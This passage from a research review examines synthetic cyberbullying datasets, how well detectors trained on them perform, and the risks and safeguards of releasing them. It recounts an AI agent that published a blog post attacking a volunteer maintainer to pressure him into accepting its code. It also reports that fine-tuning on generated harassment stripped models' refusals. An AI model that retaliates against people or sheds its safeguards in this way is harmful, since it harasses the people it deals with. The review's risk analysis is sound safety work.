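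### Testing role-play detectors on generated text

Kazemi and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training detectors on the pupils' messages and testing them on each model's conversations. The table compares the detectors' scores with the best score possible by giving every message the same answer.

| Test conversations | Harm-F1 | Always "harmful" | Accuracy | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
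| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama | 61.7% | 55.7% | 71.5% | 61.4% |
| Grok | 75.7% | 69.8% | 74.8% | 53.6% |

The gap between 37.9% and 75.7% overstates the difference in the detectors' performance, because a larger share of Grok's messages were harmful, which makes a high harm-F1 easier to reach. On Grok's text, the detectors beat the program that flags everything by only six points. Still, the scores imply that the detectors flagged about 73% of the messages labelled harmful in Grok's conversations, but only 28% of those in GPT-4o's.

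Kazemi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's conversations expose blind spots in detectors trained only on authentic data. They may be right, since polite exclusion is easy to miss. But the study scored the detectors against GPT-4o's unchecked labels, so when a detector classifies a message as harmless and GPT-4o labeled it harmful, the detector may be correct.

If GPT-4o mislabels generated messages as often as it mislabels the pupils' messages, even a perfect detector would score only about 73% on GPT-4o's conversations and 85% on Grok's, because it would lose points wherever the labels were wrong. Label errors at this rate can't explain a score as low as 37.9%, but GPT-4o may well make more errors on its own mild conversations. To establish whether the detector has blind spots, people would need to label the messages on which it and GPT-4o disagree.

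### Recognising roles in BullyBench

BullyBench sets the harder task of deciding from a single message whether its writer is a bully, a victim, an enabler or a defender. Verma and colleagues trained two older language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on Llama's conversations combined with translated French and Italian role-play. They tested both models on the 553 messages written with Irish teenagers and compared them with Llama 3.3, which received a few examples in its prompt but no further training.

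| Model | All roles | Defender | Enabler | Bully | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, a few examples | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa, trained | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2, trained | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

All scores are F1, and the first column is the average over the four roles. The trained models beat random guessing, which would average about 0.22, but they recognised victims poorly. Victims wrote 22% of the messages in Llama's conversations and under 5% in the teenagers' set, while bullies wrote 37% and 18%, respectively. A model that learns how common each role is from the generated conversations will therefore overestimate the share of messages written by victims and bullies.

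The training conversations also seem to have prepared the models poorly for the teenagers' writing. The best RoBERTa model averaged 0.52 on held-out conversations from the same sources as the training data, but only 0.40 on the teenagers' set. Llama 3.3 without extra training scored higher on the teenagers' set (0.49) than on the held-out conversations (0.41).

Verma and colleagues also trained models on the translated role-play alone. The two best versions of each model used the combined data, which is mild evidence that Llama's conversations helped. But the published tables don't give scores for models trained without those conversations, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The combined set is also larger. The researchers picked the best results from many configurations, so the published scores are somewhat optimistic.

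Better training data may not solve the main difficulty, which is that people in different roles often write similar messages. The most common error was confusing bullies with enablers, who often write the same kinds of insult. A short demand to stop could come from a victim or a defender. Verma and colleagues conclude that classifying single messages is probably the wrong approach to this task. Generated conversations might be more useful for training a detector that also reads the preceding messages, because they include the complete context and a role for every speaker. None of these experiments involved training such a detector.

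### Evidence from hate speech and toxicity

Generated data has worked better for detecting hate speech, where a single statement usually contains the evidence. The strongest recent result is from Zhang and colleagues, who used eight models to generate about 791,000 usable texts for *PersonaHate*. They selected 67,452 of these, half of them hateful, spread almost evenly over 34 target groups. A detector with 184 million parameters, trained only on this selection, reached an average F1 of 77.5% on four outside test sets. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the selection raised its average F1 from 70.7% to 78.4%.

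This is good evidence that a detector trained on generated text can recognise abuse written by people. But one of the four test sets is itself generated, and Zhang and colleagues used another to decide how many of their six automatic judges had to label a text hateful. In their figures, Cardiff-RoBERTa, a detector trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets, averages 78.5% on the same tests. Some of those datasets may overlap with the test sets, which would inflate its score. Generated data therefore seems roughly competitive with existing data here, but not clearly better.

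*PersonaHate* differs from *SynBullying* in ways that may explain its success. It used 2,285 character descriptions and eight models, while each *SynBullying* training set comes from one model and four prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that covering many groups and using several models improved the detectors by more than the extra text alone could explain. A bullying dataset built this way would need hundreds of different quarrels. They also compared 400 of their labels with human judgments, and the labels matched the majority view 87% of the time.

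Fine-tuning the generator, or training it further on examples of the text it should write, can also help. Hui and colleagues found that text from prompts alone was often repetitive and blunt. When they fine-tuned Mistral on a mixture of human-labelled hateful, violent and sexual text, the F1 of detectors trained on its output rose from 0.61 to 0.67 for hate speech and from 0.53 to 0.84 for sexual content, but fell slightly for self-harm, which was not in the mixture. This method needs thousands of real examples, so it suits a company with a large archive better than a team with ten role-plays.

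Other studies support using generated text as a supplement. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) added generated posts to human-written ones so that the same expressions appeared in many combinations. Detectors then did better on unfamiliar kinds of hate speech, such as attacks on new targets, and no worse on familiar ones. The generated posts filled a specific gap in the human data, whereas *SynBullying* mostly adds more conversations about quarrels that the role-play already covers.

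Machine labels on real text have also helped in detecting hateful language more broadly, though mostly with small models. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), adding web text labeled by several language models improved F1 by 10.6% for a model with one billion parameters, but by only 0.6% for one with 14 billion. A detector that has to run on a phone is therefore more likely to benefit than a large one on a company's servers.

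The least encouraging result comes from a different task, rewriting toxic sentences politely. Pletenev and colleagues trained models for this task on either human-written or generated toxic sentences. The model trained on human-written text scored 0.481 on their main measure, and every model trained on generated text scored lower, by up to 0.159. The researchers attribute the gap to the narrow range of insults in the generated text, which could also harm a bullying detector.

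### Which uses the results support

The results don't support replacing authentic conversations with generated ones. Llama's conversations are better than nothing if a team has no suitable messages, but a detector trained on a few hundred authentic messages was of similar quality. Collecting and labelling a small authentic set would usually be a better use of effort, especially since the team needs one for testing anyway.

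Even the detector trained on authentic data is far from ready for use on a child's phone. About 30% of the role-played messages are harmful, but the share would be much lower in ordinary chats. If it were 5% and the detectors' error rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of the warnings from the detector trained on authentic data would be correct, and about a fifth of those from the detector trained on Llama-generated data.

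Adding generated text to authentic text, known as augmentation, is more promising, but the evidence for it comes mainly from hate speech research. Kazemi and colleagues recommend generated conversations for augmentation and for early training before a detector sees authentic data. They advise against relying on them for rare types of bullying, humour or the way a quarrel develops. The advice is sensible, but it conflicts with one of the main reasons for generating data, which is to obtain examples that are rare in real collections.

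*SynBullying* recommends Grok's conversations as a worst case for stress tests. They are the most hostile, but they were the easiest of the three sets for detectors trained on authentic conversations, so passing this test would show little. GPT-4o's conversations are harder and may be more useful for finding subtle messages that a detector misses, if people label them first. Generated text would also be suitable for testing detectors if bullies start using language models to write their insults.

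The most useful next experiment would add generated conversations to authentic sets of several sizes and test the detectors on a scenario missing from the authentic training data. It should include newer models and report how much results vary between runs and between conversations. It should also train control detectors on repeated copies of the authentic messages, to show whether any gain comes from new content or only from longer training.

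## The risks of producing and sharing bullying conversations at scale

Someone could reuse a prompt for generating bullying conversations against a real person, or train an abusive bot on the text. The text could also end up in the training data of general-purpose models, and people who read it may find it distressing. A flawed detector could treat children unfairly. The *SynBullying* and BullyBench papers report no misuse of their data, so most of the evidence of these risks comes from related problems.

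### Harassment of a real person

A prompt that turns a short description of a quarrel into a hundred messages would work equally well if the quarrel involved a real classmate. Because the prompt assigns roles, it would write messages for both the bullies and their supporters. One person with several accounts could post them all, and the victim might believe that half the class had joined in. This would create a power imbalance in the bully's favour. Someone could also present a generated conversation as a real chat and get an innocent pupil into trouble.

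Both possibilities are hypothetical, and a bully who knows the victim rarely needs help with insults. A language model would mostly let the bully send more messages and keep sending them for longer. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents whose safeguards have failed could harass someone faster and more persistently than any single person could.

In February 2026, an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. The agent replied to the rejection with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously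 and apologised. According to The Decoder, the operator called the project a social experiment and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication.

This is good evidence that an agent can publish a personal attack, but weaker evidence that it can do so without being asked, because that claim depends on an anonymous account. We can learn little from it about cyberbullying among teenagers, because the target was an adult and the attack centred on one post. Nothing suggests that a bullying dataset played any part.

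### Training an abusive bot

The best evidence on training comes from Padhi and colleagues, who generated about 14,000 harassment conversations, each between one harasser and one victim, using themes from real Instagram and Twitter posts. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on some of this text. Each model then played both parts in simulated exchanges, and another language model checked the first five messages for harassment. The ranges in the table cover four versions of the simulation.

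| | Llama, original | Llama, further trained | Gemini, original | Gemini, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with any harassment | 57–64% | 96–97% | 39–100% | 95–99% |
| Exchanges with insults | 44–51% | 85–88% | 27–98% | 85–95% |
| Exchanges with attacks on race, culture or sexuality | 8–9% | 25–41% | 6–27% | 20–22% |
| Messages that were refusals | 11–13% | 1% | 8–26% | 5–6% |

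The effect on Llama may be larger than the first row suggests. Padhi and colleagues took each exchange's opening message from their generated data, and in their main comparison about 41% of these messages contained an insult, both before and after the training. Some of the original model's harassment may therefore have come from the opening message. By the fifth message, the original Llama was insulting its partner in 13% of exchanges and the retrained one in 68%.

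For Gemini, the effect of training depends on the version of the simulation. In the simplest version, training raised the share of exchanges with harassment from 39% to 99%. In two of the others, the original model already harassed its partner in at least 98% of exchanges, so training could raise the share by at most two percentage points.

Padhi and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on preventing sexual and racial abuse and left ordinary insults less restricted. The original models' scores fit this explanation. But training on generated harassment also weakened Llama's safeguards around race, culture and sexuality, so a bot trained on general abuse may also produce discriminatory abuse.

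The study is strong evidence that generated text can make a small open model reliably abusive. It doesn't show how many conversations this takes, so we can't tell whether the 120 in *SynBullying* would be enough. The victims were also language models, so the study measured what the agents wrote, not how much it would hurt anyone. People who want an abusive bot may not need to train one, since Pletenev and colleagues used existing open models that had already lost their tendency to refuse.

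### Text that enters general training data

Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from public websites, and they may collect public datasets too. The direct effect of *SynBullying* would be tiny. Its message counts and average lengths imply about 162,000 words and punctuation marks, which would be about one in 60 million in a training collection of ten trillion.

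Test contamination is a more realistic problem. If a future model is trained on the *SynBullying* conversations and their labels, it may score well on them because it has memorized the answers. The same would apply to BullyBench, which Verma and colleagues designed as a test set and shared on GitHub. Copies can also lose their documentation, and a later researcher might then mistake a file of synthetic class chats for real ones and use it as evidence of how teenagers talk. No study has traced either dataset into a model's training data, so for now both problems are only plausible.

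### Detectors that blame victims or miss exclusion

The labelling rules for *SynBullying* count a victim's message as harmful if the victim swears back at the bullies. The label is a reasonable description of the text, but it becomes unfair if software treats everyone who sends a harmful message as a bully. The planned detector for children's phones would also check the messages a child sends, so after a week of abuse and one angry reply, it could warn a victim's parents about their own child's behaviour.

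The role-play suggests how often this could happen. If the swearing rates that Kazemi and colleagues report for each role are percentages of messages, as seems likely, about a fifth of the messages with swearing came from the victim or a victim supporter. The share in Llama's conversations is about the same. Replacing Llama's data with authentic data would therefore not remove the problem, which arises mainly because the detector judges messages one at a time.

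Generated data can also introduce new errors. Grok's victim supporters do little but defend, so a program that learns roles from them may misclassify a defender who insults a bully as a bully. Grok and Llama both overproduced some discriminatory insults and wrote too little encouragement of harassment. Grok also wrote too few curses and exclusions, and Llama wrote too little defamation. A detector trained on their text would learn from many crude insults but fewer examples of one pupil urging others on or telling someone they are not wanted.

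There is fairly good evidence that the text contains these distortions, but the evidence that they make detectors unfair is indirect, because neither *Synthetic vs. Gold* nor *SynBullying* reports a detector's errors separately for victims and bullies. Researchers could check this with little extra work by using the existing role-play to compare how often a detector flags harmless messages from people in each role, and how many acts of exclusion it misses. Kazemi and colleagues advise against treating generated conversations as a faithful substitute for real ones when evaluating models for sensitive applications.

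An unfair detector seems the most likely of these harms, because it requires no malice. A company only has to train on the data, see a good average score and release the product.

### Distress, and the exposure that generation avoids

The strongest ethical argument for generated conversations is that they can spare both children and annotators harm. Kazemi and colleagues cite research on the emotional toll of labelling hate speech. If two people had independently done the labelling that GPT-4o did for *SynBullying*, they would have read 24,060 messages between them.

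The saving is smaller than this comparison suggests, because without the models nobody would have had those messages to label. People also read some of the conversations while improving the prompt, and three experts later judged 72 generated snippets, for a total of 4,320 message readings. Checking GPT-4o's labels properly would require more reading. Generation reduces how much abuse people read per message in the dataset, but the total could still rise if researchers respond by making much larger datasets.

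The benefit to children also depends on whether generated data replaces data from other sources. Researchers may organise fewer role-plays if they can generate conversations, but teams building detectors still need authentic messages.

Study participants can find even fictional bullying upsetting. Yang and colleagues had 34 adults use their simulated social network. The researchers told participants in advance that they would see bullying of fictional characters, watched for distress and asked about it afterwards. When participants raised concerns about particular posts, the researchers reworded those posts for later sessions, and nobody withdrew from the study. This suggests that adult volunteers can tolerate short sessions with precautions, but it is weak evidence about teenagers, people with a history of being bullied, or staff who read such text for months.

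### What 120 conversations add

Judging a release requires estimating its marginal risk, which is the harm it would add to what would happen anyway. Most of the raw material for abuse is already available. *A Multi-Platform Cyberbullying and Toxic Span Detection Dataset for Advanced NLP* (2026) openly published 75,000 posts and comments from Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and news sites. If its seven categories are equal in size, about 64,000 of these records are toxic. By comparison, GPT-4o labelled about 5,000 messages in *SynBullying* as harmful. Another public dataset, *CyberbullyX-63K*, consists of real tweets in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

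Unlike collections of single posts, *SynBullying* contains whole group conversations with a role for every speaker. This structure could help in training a detector or a bot that joins in group bullying. But anyone capable of training such a bot could also generate conversations for it, and Padhi and colleagues generated more than 100 times as many as *SynBullying* contains.

The fixed dataset is also a poor tool for harassing a particular person. It covers four quarrels among pupils who have role codes instead of names, and one quarrel is about a platform that closed years ago. A harasser would have to rewrite the messages to fit a real victim, and it would be easier to write new ones.

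A reusable pipeline (a prompt template together with the code that runs it and stores the results) is riskier than a dataset because its user can change the target. The user can add details about a real person, generate a new attack every day and switch to other languages. The pipeline also improves whenever someone connects it to a better model, while a dataset from early 2025 becomes outdated. Pipelines are also becoming easier to use. Yang and colleagues published the full instructions for their agents and released the underlying platform, which people can configure without writing code. They wanted to help researchers study and encourage good behaviour online, and the platform has clear value for that. But the marginal risk of a general tool depends on everything its users might do with it, which nobody can list in advance.

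This distinction matters less for *SynBullying* because its pipeline is so simple. It consists of one paragraph and four short scenarios, and a person with no technical skill could write something similar in a few minutes. Publishing the conversations therefore seems to add little risk, and publishing the prompt only slightly more. A pipeline that reliably overcame refusals or automatically gathered details about a target would pose a greater risk.

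### Who can obtain the data

The March 2026 version of the *SynBullying* paper links to a public copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. In the paper's ethics section, however, Kazemi and colleagues say that only researchers and practitioners should have access, recommend limiting access to "authorized personnel", and forbid using the data to generate harmful content.

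These statements are hard to reconcile. The paper does not describe an application form, a check on who is asking, or a data licence that would make the restrictions binding. The open licence it mentions covers the manuscript. Hugging Face lets owners require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading a dataset. This would partly enforce the restrictions, although people who are not researchers could still accept the conditions. Owners can change these settings at any time, so the current terms are those on the dataset's page, not those in the paper.

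Datasets in this field commonly come with a stated purpose but no checks. *CyberbullyX-63K* describes its tweets as intended for academic and non-commercial research, and its documentation explains how to collect more. Honest users can learn the intended use from such a statement, and it may help if someone later complains about misuse, but it can't stop anyone from downloading the file.

*AgentHarm* (2024), which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, is more open about the trade-off. It says that people could use the test to make agents more harmful, as they could with any test that measures harmfulness. Partly for this reason, its tasks use a fixed set of tools and don't interact with the real world. A bullying dataset can follow the same principle by keeping its pupils, schools and incidents fictional, as *SynBullying* does.

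### Fictional minors and the law

The labelling scheme for *SynBullying* lists sexual harassment among its twelve types of harm, and the published chart of bullying types includes it as a category. The paper doesn't state how many generated messages received this label. The number may be small, but even a few such messages deserve attention because the characters are teenagers. The prompt doesn't give their ages, and the pupils in the original role-play were 12 or 13.

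The scheme also has a category for "harmless" sexual talk, which it defines as consensual or neutral. That definition may suit posts by adults, but it fits poorly when the characters could be 12. A researcher who filters out harassment and keeps every message labelled "harmless" might retain sexual text about children. Before release, a person should read every message with either label, remove any sexual description of a minor, and report how many messages this affected.

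The law on such text varies between countries. In the United States, the federal definition of child pornography covers visual depictions but not text alone, although obscenity law can apply to writing. Canada's Criminal Code covers some written material, including text that mainly describes, for a sexual purpose, unlawful sexual activity with a person under 18. The Code provides a defence for material that has a legitimate scientific or educational purpose and poses no undue risk to minors. An insult or an unwanted request in a bullying conversation would probably fall outside these provisions, but a model can generate content that the researcher didn't expect, and people can download a public dataset in countries with different laws.

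Sharing a generated bullying conversation can be illegal if the victim is a real person. In Ireland, where most of the *SynBullying* researchers work, the Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020 makes it an offence to send or publish a threatening or grossly offensive message to or about another person with intent to cause harm. This applies whether a person or a language model wrote the message. Defamation and data protection laws may also apply when a generated conversation names a real child.

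Chatbots that themselves bully children raise a newer legal question. In *This Back-to-School Season, Create Bully-Bot Free Zones for Children and Teenagers*, Plunkett (2026) argues that US state lawmakers and regulators should prohibit companion chatbots that interact with minors as bullies. Such a rule would apply when a bot trained on bullying data reaches a child, which is better than regulating the data itself. Lawmakers would need to word it carefully, though, because a broad ban might also cover a supervised school exercise in which pupils practise responding to a simulated bully.

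### What each safeguard prevents and costs

Provider rules against harassment apply to some of these uses, but research teams can also take precautions of their own. The table compares six.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main weakness | Effect on reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local generation | Private text reaching a provider | No provider can notice misuse | Usually helps |
| Ethics review | Harm to participants and staff | May not cover fully generated data | Little, apart from delay |
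| Access control | Casual misuse and automatic copying | Approved users can pass on copies | Slows independent checks |
| Provenance marks | Mistaking generated text for real text | Often easy to remove | Usually little |
| Withheld prompts | Copying of the exact procedure | A simple substitute may work | Severe |
| Documentation | Mistakes by honest users | Doesn't stop malicious users | Helps |

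Verma and colleagues chose to generate conversations locally for privacy and control. Local generation also prevents a company from changing or withdrawing the model halfway through a project. However, it requires expensive hardware and removes an outside observer who might notice if a team member began generating abuse about a real person. A team that works locally should therefore keep logs and have them reviewed by someone who did not generate the conversations.

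Ethics review protected the participants in Yang and colleagues' study, but review boards mainly consider research on people, so a project in which language models write and label all the data may never go before one. The ethics section of *SynBullying* discusses privacy, bias and misuse but does not mention board approval. Universities could ask for a short review whenever researchers plan to generate large amounts of abusive text about minors, even if the project has no human participants.

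Access control works best if it starts before publication, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. It can also be limited to part of a dataset. Grok wrote a third of the *SynBullying* conversations but about 72% of the messages that the toxicity classifier labelled toxic. Researchers could publish the GPT-4o and Llama conversations openly and release Grok's on request. This would do little harm to detector training, since adding Grok's conversations to the authentic ones slightly lowered detectors' scores. Anyone comparing the models would need permission to use the full set, but others could check most of the work without it.

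A provenance mark shows where text came from. The simplest is a field beside every message that gives the model, its version and the date. Another is a canary, a unique random string that developers can search for when they want to exclude a dataset from training. Both are easy to add, but someone who copies only the messages will lose them. A watermark makes a model use certain words more often, in a pattern that software can detect. It is harder to remove, but it changes the text slightly, which is a drawback in research that compares vocabulary.

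Withholding the prompt is the least attractive of the six options for a project as simple as *SynBullying*. Assigning roles was enough on its own to produce harassment in Campedelli and colleagues' guard and prisoner conversations, so a person who wants hostile text may not need a carefully refined prompt. Withholding it would also deprive readers of essential information, such as the request for strong language that may account for some of Grok's swearing. Withholding makes more sense for instructions meant mainly to overcome a model's safeguards. Researchers can describe the purpose and results of those instructions in general terms and give reviewers the full text in confidence.

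Documentation is the best protection against unfair detectors. A bullying dataset's documentation should state the refusal counts, who labelled the messages and how accurately, which types of bullying are too common or too rare, and what the data is unsuitable for. It should also warn readers about the content and report any sexual material. A company that reads this before training a detector has a reason to test it on messages from victims who swear back.
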